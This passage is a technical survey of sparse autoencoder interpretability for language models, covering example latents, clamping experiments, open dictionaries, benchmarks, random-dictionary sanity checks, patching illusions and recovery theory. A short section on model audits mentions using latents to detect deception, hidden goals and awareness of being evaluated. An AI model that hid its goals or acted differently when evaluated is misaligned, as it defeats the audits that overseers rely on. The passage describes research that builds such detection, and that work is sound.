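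Other latents respond to a context, and the best-documented example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron that behaves most like it responds to a mix of non-English languages. The latent misses some Arabic, such as the prefix that means "the", but a second Arabic latent fires there.

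Many latents respond to a particular token in a particular context. One dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. This could be because the model binds a word to its context, or because the sparsity penalty favours one active latent over two.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found much more abstract latents. One fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and on calls to a function with the wrong kind of input, so they labelled it "code error". Another fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including one that only calls another function to do the adding. Others fire on a certain position in a list, whatever the item is, but only from the second line of a series of lists, presumably because the pattern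 isn't clear before then.

A latent is often easier to understand by the output it promotes. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on certain apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Bricken and colleagues found a subtler case in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 512-latent dictionary had one base64 latent, and their 4,096-latent dictionary had three: one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. The digit latent promotes nearly the same next tokens as the letter latent, except for other digits, because the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

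Some latents appear to hold the intermediate results of a computation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They switched off each active latent in turn to see which mattered most for the answer "sad". The top two were a latent for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, which was active before the model had written the word. Ranking the latents by activation was less helpful. Among those that don't fire on the marker at the start of the text, the latent for wanting to be alone ranked first, but the next two were for the word "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone".

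### One latent from text to behaviour

Researchers label a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly, and then they test the label. For one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, the passages in Templeton and colleagues' paper include one about travellers hurrying to see a bridge before sunset, one describing the park next to it and one comparing it with another bridge of a similar colour. All of them name the Golden Gate Bridge, which suggests the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

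The strongest examples might not be typical, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 passages on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the label well, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. These ratings don't measure how often the latent fires when the bridge is present. As a basic check of that, they tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. On every sentence, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text.

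The last step is to see how the model's output changes when the latent is clamped, meaning its activation is replaced with a fixed number at every token. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its highest normal activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This is stronger evidence than the passages alone, because the label came from texts about the bridge and the test used unrelated prompts. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range. The experiment shows that the direction can produce talk of the bridge, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses the direction at ordinary strengths.

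Clamping can also alter a calculation. With the addition latent clamped at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as returning a sum. Raising the code-error latent made the model output an error message for correct code. Setting that latent to strongly negative values made the model ignore a real bug and, with one prompt, rewrite the code without the bug.

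### Open dictionaries

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so their work depends on dictionaries for models with public weights. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of dictionaries for the models Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with separate dictionaries for the chat versions. The dictionaries have from about 16,000 to 1 million latents and use JumpReLU with Matryoshka nesting and a sparsity penalty that pushes the number of active latents towards a target. A further penalty on latents that fire too often eliminated those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test the latents' labels, McDougall and colleagues asked a language model to use them to distinguish passages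 on which a latent fires from passages on which it doesn't. Rarer latents scored slightly better. Wider dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but width had little effect on these scores. Google DeepMind gives the example of a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still expected the dictionaries to be useful to others. Other groups have continued to release dictionaries, including Goodfire, whose *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's models. By mid-2026 Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, listed dictionaries for newer open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. Some come from the models' own developers, such as Alibaba, which released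 the Qwen Scope collection for its Qwen models in May 2026. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page lists a dictionary from that collection with about 80,000 latents for layer 31.

### Reading a latent from the weights

Passages show only when a latent fires, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) estimates what the latent does from the weights, without running any text through the model. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final activation vector with a vector for that token. The inner products of a latent's decoder direction with the same vectors therefore estimate which tokens the latent promotes. Comparing the encoder row with the vectors the model looks up for input tokens shows which tokens tend to switch the latent on.

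For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the ten most promoted tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng counted a latent as coherent if its top tokens had similar spellings and vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B passed. That share depends on the cut-offs, which they set for each criterion at the median of one chosen layer, but the pattern across layers changed little when they moved the cut-offs. In the Gemma models, coherent latents were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, early latents mostly recognised input tokens and late ones mostly promoted output tokens.

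To test these predictions, Liu and Deng removed coherent latents while the model was running. The median change in the score of a latent's top token ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the layers they tested. For comparison latents of matched size that fired at the same place, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. They used the passage on which each latent fired most strongly, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller.

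A latent that fails the test for coherence may still affect attention. It can change which tokens its own token attends to in the next layer, or make later tokens more likely to attend to its own. Neither effect shows up in a list of promoted words. Liu and Deng found that latents were most involved in attention in the middle layers, where coherent latents were less common in the Gemma models.

### Model audits and whole turns

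Researchers audit a model by examining it for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving its users. In July 2025, Anthropic published a note on AI agents that carry out these audits, partly with interpretability tools. That September, McDougall and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem whether sparse autoencoders could reveal deceptive planning or hidden goals.

By June 2026, Anthropic had described a regular procedure in which researchers start from a conversation where the model behaved worryingly and look for important latents that were active in it. Some represent broader tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. Researchers can then monitor these latents in other conversations, or trace how they contribute to the behaviour. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, researchers compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups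 of relevant latents. These accounts describe how Anthropic uses the method but don't measure how often a latent led auditors to the right conclusion.

Anthropic also described two practical obstacles. An ordinary dictionary gives a separate list of latents for every token, so a 500-token reply with 50 active latents per token produces 25,000 activations to look through. Many of those latents concern syntax or particular words, which matter little in an audit.

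Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore tried averaging the activation vectors over a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the model, and training a dictionary on the averages. The same reply has only 50 active latents in this dictionary. The researchers compared it with an ordinary dictionary on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, using a large collection of real chat conversations. In one exchange, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The most active latents in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

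Averaging loses detail, however. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given only a turn's latents and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged dictionary and 95% with the ordinary one, whose latents often point to specific words. But when it judged which set of latents described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

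## How can one tell whether a latent means anything?

Most of the findings so far depend on names that people or language models gave to latents after looking at the text that activates them. Suppose someone names a latent "French" because it fires on French text. The name might mean that the decoder direction matches the one the model uses for French (recoverability), or only that the name predicts when the latent fires (semantic interpretability). It might also mean that the model relies on this direction to continue a French sentence (mechanistic faithfulness), or that an engineer can use it to detect French or change the language of a reply (behavioural utility). Lamsiyah and colleagues treat these as four separate claims. For example, a latent may track French perfectly in a model that never uses that information, and a direction that switches replies into French need not be the one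 the model normally uses.

Each claim about a latent needs its own test. Researchers can directly check whether a latent matches a true feature direction only on artificial data, where they know the true directions. A latent's label has to predict when the latent fires on unseen text. To find out whether the model uses a latent, researchers edit it and check whether the output changes, but they also have to rule out other explanations for the change. To judge whether a latent is useful, they compare it with the alternative, which is often a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors to detect one chosen property.

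### Scoring a label on unseen text

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models do most of the labeling. In a typical procedure, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a latent fired most strongly and asked it for a short description of the latent. A separate copy of the model then had to use only that description to distinguish 50 passages on which the latent fired, at various strengths, from 50 random passages on which it didn't. The score is the share of passages it classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

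In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) call this kind of test detection and mainly use a stricter one called fuzzing. Fuzzing marks certain tokens in each passage, and the judge has to decide whether those tokens activate the latent. A label that fits the passage but not the specific tokens that activate the latent can therefore pass detection and fail fuzzing. Both tests require less compute than predicting activation strengths, the method Cunningham and colleagues used.

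A label that is too broad can still score well when the non-activating passages are chosen at random. Suppose a latent fires only on tennis but its label is "sport". All 50 activating passages fit the label. If two of the 50 random passages are about other sports, the judge gets only those two wrong, and the label scores 0.98. If the random passages were replaced with 50 about football, the score would fall to 0.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the target but should not activate the latent. They also recommend checking whether the same description fits other latents equally well.

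### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most new designs had competed on reconstruction at a given sparsity, which says little about whether the latents are any use. It has eight measures, and label scoring is one of them. Another is loss recovered, the measure on which GPT-4's largest dictionary scored 98.2%:

(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's prediction loss with its own activation vectors, H* is the loss when the reconstructions replace those vectors, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. If H is 2.0, H* is 2.2 and H₀ is 10, the score is 0.975.

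Sparse probing tests whether a few latents track a known concept, such as positive sentiment. It picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those alone. With k = 1, high accuracy means a single latent separates the examples well.

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. The test copies some latent activations from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A mask trained for this task selects which latents to copy. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages the success rates for changing the target fact and preserving the others.

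Two more measures involve setting latents to zero. For spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on data in which profession and gender coincide, then zero the latents most associated with gender. The score depends on how much better the classifier then identifies profession. For targeted probe perturbation, they zero the latents for one class, such as one profession, and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The remaining measures concern absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases, and unlearning, which means suppressing knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.

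At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing and the two tests that remove latents.

### Editing a latent and keeping the error

Tests that edit latents can easily change more than they intend to. Write h for the activation vector (x in the earlier formulas), D for the matrix of decoder directions, b for the baseline and e for the reconstruction error. Then

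h = b + Dz + e

To edit a latent, we replace the activations z with new ones, z′. The obvious next step is to decode them and give the model b + Dz′, but this also deletes e. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the version that keeps it:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose the activation vector h is (3, 1), the baseline is zero and the only active latent has direction (1, 0) and activation 3. The reconstruction is (3, 0) and the error is (0, 1). If we lower the latent to 2 and keep the error, the model receives (2, 1). If we drop the error, it receives (2, 0), and any later layer that uses the second number will respond to a change unrelated to the latent. Dropping the error would change the vector to (3, 0) even if we left the latent at 3. Reconstructions damaged GPT-4's predictions considerably, so this side effect can be larger than the effect of changing the latent.

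Even when an edit keeps the reconstruction error, the model might never produce the edited vector on its own, especially if the edit is large. Researchers can compare the edit with one of the same size in a random direction, use activation values that occur naturally, and measure the effect on unrelated tasks. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by another path.

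### A successful edit through an unused path

Even a clean edit with the expected result can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which means copying all or part of an internal vector from one run of a model into another. They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that turns its input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output equals the input because the third number passes it through. The first number also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

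With input 1 the three numbers are (1, 0, 1), and with input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0). The runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the first run gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the third number, which normally alone determines the output, is still 1. The patch changed the output because it turned part of the difference in the first number, which the network doesn't use, into a change in the second, which is normally always 0.

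Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, which resemble the earlier one about Alice and Bob, Mary and John visit a shop, John hands someone a bottle of milk, and the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction in the space of layer 8's neuron activations so that patching along it would make the model choose the other name. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, yet copying the values of all the layer's neurons increased that preference by 8%. The layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the activation space have no effect on anything later. When they removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

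Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this removal test also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, patching along (0, 0, 1), the direction that carries the real signal, changes the output from 1 to 5. After removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, they got only 1.8, because they left the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again, but the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network this small. Wu and colleagues also noted that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting half of the preference matters, because several components usually contribute to one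 answer.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) have since explained how patching part of a layer can have a larger effect than patching all of it, a comparison that doesn't depend on the removal test. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, which would be about 55 percentage points in the GPT-2 example if the approximation holds. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours parts whose effect exceeds that of the whole. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions just before the output to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A large effect is therefore weak evidence unless researchers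 compare it with the effect of patching the whole vector.

None of these three papers shows that sparse autoencoder latents have this problem, and dictionary training does not reward latents for changing the model's output. But researchers often choose latents by their effect on the output, and RAVEL's mask is designed to do the same.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues first tested recovery. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation vector from about 20 of them. They gave each of four designs the correct number of latents and the correct average number active, then looked for the decoder direction closest to each true one. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none,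 even though they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two directions of length 1.)

Real features differ widely in frequency, so in a second version some features were up to 20,000 times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Unlike real features, the features in both versions were independent of one another.

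On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 74,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three partly random versions. One had a decoder frozen at its random starting weights, and another had an encoder frozen the same way. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The best partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test).

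The last two of these scores come from different versions. The table gives the averages over three runs for BatchTopK with 160 active latents.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

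The frozen decoder nearly matched the trained dictionary on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also tested a later layer and Llama 3 8B. Across all their repeated runs, the trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training usually helps, but often by so little that a good score is poor evidence that the dictionary was trained.

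Training also still shapes the partly random dictionaries. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and label scores and sparse probing depend only on when latents fire. A soft-frozen direction can combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to it, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7. But raising the limit on the soft-frozen decoder from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves much less room to learn, lowered the editing score only to 0.681 and the probing score only to 0.637.

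### Dictionaries for untrained models

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its dictionary cannot contain learned features. Yet for the larger models, labels for the random copies' latents scored about as well on fuzzing as labels for the trained models' latents. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could use their scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

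A control experiment suggests why. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random starting vector, the label scores fell to near chance. Without this change, a token such as "cat" starts from the same vector each time, even in most of the random models. A dictionary can then learn a latent for "cat", and a judge can label it correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

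Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained models and models with random weights when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, while in random models most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent like Claude 3 Sonnet's "code error", which responds to many kinds of mistake, is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds to a single word, even if their labels score equally well.

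### Testing the tests

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined five of SAEBench's measures and a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. To measure noise, Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035 on one-latent probing, or 0.016 on label scoring. Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen-decoder dictionaries differed by 0.03 on probing, which is about the same size as this noise and was not statistically significant in their own three runs.

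A good measure should also rise as a dictionary trains. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. Chanin then scored 35 dictionaries trained on artificial data with known features, along with a perfect dictionary built from the true directions. When the test removed the standard ten latents, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal, and targeted probe perturbation scores barely correlated with how well a dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures, which would leave three of the five on which Matryoshka dictionaries led.

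Sparse probing did better. For features that the dictionaries had room to represent, its scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with how well the dictionaries matched the true directions. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Chanin couldn't compare label scoring or RAVEL with the truth, because both require real language. So nobody knows how well these two measures track the quality of a dictionary, and two of the three near-ties that Korznikov and colleagues reported were on them.

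### Empty dictionaries or weak metrics?

These results could mean that dictionaries contain little of what a model has learned, or that the metrics can't detect what the dictionaries contain. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second explanation, and describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. Later work has used the result in the same way. Chanin cites it among other benchmark failures, and Lamsiyah and colleagues list random dictionaries and random models among the checks on a latent's label.

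Weak metrics are a better explanation for the near-ties than meaningless latents. Trained dictionaries won most of the repeated comparisons, and their latents spread over more tokens in later layers, while those of random models did not. Neither would be expected if the trained latents meant nothing. The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss, because Korznikov and colleagues compared the dictionaries with the true features instead of relying on a benchmark. Three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features when frequencies varied. If real activations are similar, dictionaries trained on them contain some real features but miss most of the rare ones. Switching to TopK is not enough to fix this, because its advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where partly random TopK dictionaries again came close to the trained one.

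These averages are weak evidence about whether an individual latent means anything. There is stronger evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge latent than any benchmark score could provide, because it fired on the bridge in several languages and in pictures, and clamping it changed what the model wrote about. For new designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three partly random versions on the same data and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

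## When does the method recover the true directions, and what does it miss?

Whether training finds a model's real feature directions depends partly on the features. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, three of four sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features when some were far more common than others. Similar designs recovered nearly all the features in other experiments. Mathematical work on dictionary learning explains much of this difference by showing which properties of the features make recovery possible.

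### A guarantee and its conditions

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that one way of training a sparse autoencoder recovers every feature direction if the data meet certain conditions. Each activation vector must contain only a few features, and a feature that is present must usually be reasonably strong. All features must be about equally common, and no two may appear together too often. Their directions must be nearly perpendicular, and there must be at least as many activation vectors as features.

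Even then, the dictionary is unique only up to feature splitting. Any other dictionary that fits the data exactly and meets the same conditions has almost the same directions, except that it may split a feature among several latents whose weighted sum points in that feature's direction.

The proof also assumes random feature directions and simplifies the training by having latents learn independently of one another. With three equally strong features in each vector and latents that fire on 1% of the data, its bound requires about a million latents per feature. In experiments where the latents could affect one another, Chen and colleagues often needed only about three per feature, because a latent that has learned a feature removes that feature from the error that the others are trained on.

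### Sparsity, frequency and data

Sparsity determines whether an activation vector contains enough information to identify its features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a model with a million features, of which 100 are active at once. Identifying the active features by searching for a sparse explanation takes about 920 dimensions multiplied by a constant. Simulations put that constant at about 2, for a total of roughly 1,800 dimensions, so an activation vector of 4,096 numbers would be long enough. With 500 active features, the total rises to about 7,600, and the same vector would be too short.

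Recovery also depends on the sparsity the researcher sets. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial test with 128 features, where a latent matched a feature if their cosine similarity was at least 0.9. TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents per vector, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. This is probably because, with many spare latents, mixtures of features can reconstruct the data well, so the loss does little to make any latent match a single feature. TopK isn't always this fragile. It recovered nearly all the features in a test by Chen and colleagues with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions and three features in each vector.

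The 128-feature test comes from work on Group Bias Adaptation, a training method developed by Chen and colleagues. The method controls how often each latent fires, instead of how many fire at once, by adjusting the latent's offset during training until the latent fires on a target share of the data. Different groups of latents have different targets. According to the theory, latents learn a feature present in a share f of the data if their target is between f and roughly √f. A feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens therefore needs latents that fire on between 0.01% and roughly 1% of tokens.

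This removes the need to choose K, but the targets have to cover the features' frequencies. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the method recovered 100% of the features when the targets covered these frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. For the language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Chen and colleagues used ten groups with targets from 10% down to 0.1%. By the √f rule, the rarest features the 0.1% group could learn occur about once in a million tokens.

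Using several targets also helps when some features are rarer than others. Chen and colleagues made half of the features rarer than the other half. With a single target, recovery dropped significantly once the rare features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With four targets, the method still learned many of the rare features even at ratios below 0.1.

Recovery also requires enough data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured recovery by pairing each learned latent with a true feature and averaging the correlations between how strongly the two were active. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, with 10 active at once, a classical dictionary-learning method scored about 0.5 with very little data and about 0.98 with a thousand training vectors. Sparse autoencoders did not reach that score, however much data they were trained on.

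### Overlap and scale

If two directions are close together, it is hard to tell which of them is active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical guarantee that, with k directions active at once, recovery is certain if every pair of directions has an inner product smaller in absolute value than 1/(2k − 1). The triangle from the first section fails this test for two active features, because the limit is 1/3 and its inner products are −1/2. Since v₁ + v₂ equals −v₃, a decomposition that allowed negative strengths would need only one direction to represent the sum.

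Real dictionaries also fail this test. With 50 active features, the test limits inner products to about 0.01 in size, but if 4,096 dimensions hold 16 times as many directions, some pair must reach at least 0.015 in any arrangement. The guarantee covers the worst case, though, and searches usually succeed on random directions that fail the test.

Overlap also depends on the scale of the coordinates. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, but if we multiply the first coordinate of both by 100 and rescale them to length 1, their inner product is 0.9998. This helps explain why the true directions were harder to recover from Xiao and Wilson's stretched data. The average similarity between learned and true directions fell from 0.86 when the largest stretch was 3 times the smallest to 0.74 at 10 times, 0.63 at 30 times and 0.51 at 100 times.

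The weighting of the squared error causes only part of this damage. In a separate comparison at a ratio of 100, correcting only the loss raised the similarity from 0.48 to 0.63, and also removing the stretch from the encoder's input raised it to 0.82.

Removing the stretch can also make recovery worse. Xiao and Wilson tested 16 directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. Similarity was 0.84 whenever they trained in the coordinates in which they had generated the features, and about 0.5 when they removed a stretch that was part of those coordinates or left in an extra one. Simple statistics of the training data correctly predicted which coordinates would work better in all 36 new artificial cases. Comparing reconstructions is not enough to choose the coordinates for a language model. On three small models, removing the stretch improved reconstruction of the unstretched activations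 in all 18 comparisons, but leaving it in gave a better reconstruction of the output scores in 17 of them.

### Features that occur together

Language violates the condition on co-occurrence more clearly than the others. Chen and colleagues measure co-occurrence as the share of one feature's occurrences in which another given feature is also present. For their method, the highest such share has to stay well below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. In a test with 256 features, recovery fell sharply as the share approached 1/√n, or 1/16. With a million features, the share would have to stay well below 0.1%. But every comma is a punctuation mark, so the punctuation feature is present in 100% of the comma feature's occurrences. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary designs recover features imperfectly because they ignore hierarchies of this kind.

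*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A sparsity penalty can make separating them harder by favouring a single latent for the combination, as in the earlier "red triangle" example.

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, looked for this effect in a network with two dimensions and four features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had one colour and one shape, each with its own strength. The network learned to put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular one. Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the two-dimensional vectors.

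In the first experiment by Anders and colleagues, the colour and the shape always had the same strength. The learned directions mostly pointed along the diagonals between a colour direction and a shape direction, so most latents stood for a colour and a shape together. Only one of five dictionaries contained even one of the four original directions. But readers pointed out that all the data lay on the diagonals, and Anders agreed that the diagonals were the real features of that dataset.

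The second experiment is harder to dismiss. The colour and shape now had independent strengths between 0 and 1, so the data filled a square, yet the dictionaries learned the diagonals even more consistently. The L1 penalty favours the diagonals because they need less total activation on average. For a colour of strength a and a shape of strength b, latents along the true directions have a total activation of a + b, while latents along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger of a and b. With strengths 1 and 0.5, the totals are 1.5 and 1.41. Averaged over all strengths, they are 1 and 0.94. The penalty is a better explanation than the data's directions of greatest variance, which a commenter proposed and Anders accepted, because points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction.

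Including inputs with only one feature should help. For such an input, with the feature at strength 1, the totals are 1 for the true directions and 1.41 for the diagonals. By this calculation, the true directions have the lower average penalty if more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. When Anders and colleagues tried 75%, the dictionaries found true features more often, but still not reliably, so the penalty can't be the only problem. Training must also have been getting stuck on worse solutions, which may be more common in such a tiny network. Adding a penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help.

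### The amortisation gap

Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may compute the wrong activations. It applies one learned function to every input instead of running a separate search for each. This is called amortised inference because the computation used to train the function is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's activations and the best sparse ones.

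O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a standard encoder must have an amortisation gap when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once. This holds even if there are enough dimensions for a search to find the correct feature activations. The gap arises because each latent computes only one weighted sum before applying its nonlinearity.

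The triangle shows what goes wrong. Suppose a vector (x₁, x₂) is a sum of at most two of the three directions, with non-negative strengths. The correct strength for v₁ is

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

For v₁ + v₂, which is (1/2, √3/2), the formula gives the correct value, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, whereas the inner product with v₁ gave only 1/2. But the formula weights x₂ by 1/√3 when x₂ is positive and by −1/√3 when it is negative, so a single weighted sum, which has one fixed weight for each coordinate, cannot compute it. An encoder with an extra layer can compute it exactly, because |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂).

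O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active at a time. When they supplied the correct dictionary of directions, an encoder with an extra layer matched the true strengths nearly 10% better than the standard one, and searching for the strengths separately for each input did better still. When each method had to learn its own dictionary, sparse coding, which also searches during training, recovered the strengths over 10% better than the others. It also learned better directions than the standard sparse autoencoder.

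O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and scored the labels of 500 latents from each. The median score was 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer and about 0.6 for both the standard encoder and sparse coding, though they thought they had trained the sparse-coding version poorly. The higher score with the extra layer counts against the worry that a more powerful encoder would produce less interpretable latents. It doesn't show that the latents are closer to the model's own features, because label scores can be high even for a model with random weights.

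Barin-Pacela and colleagues asked whether the encoder is the main problem. They trained dictionaries on some combinations of features and tested them on others. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never feature 1 with feature 3. An encoder can learn to rely on the pairings it has seen and then fail on the new one. A search with the true dictionary handled new combinations well at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, and a probe on the search's output was right about 97% of the time.

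Keeping the sparse autoencoder's dictionary and replacing only its encoder with the same search made little difference. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and no choice of strengths can correct that. The two results are compatible, because a sparse autoencoder learns its directions using the strengths its encoder computes. If those strengths are wrong during training, the directions will be too.

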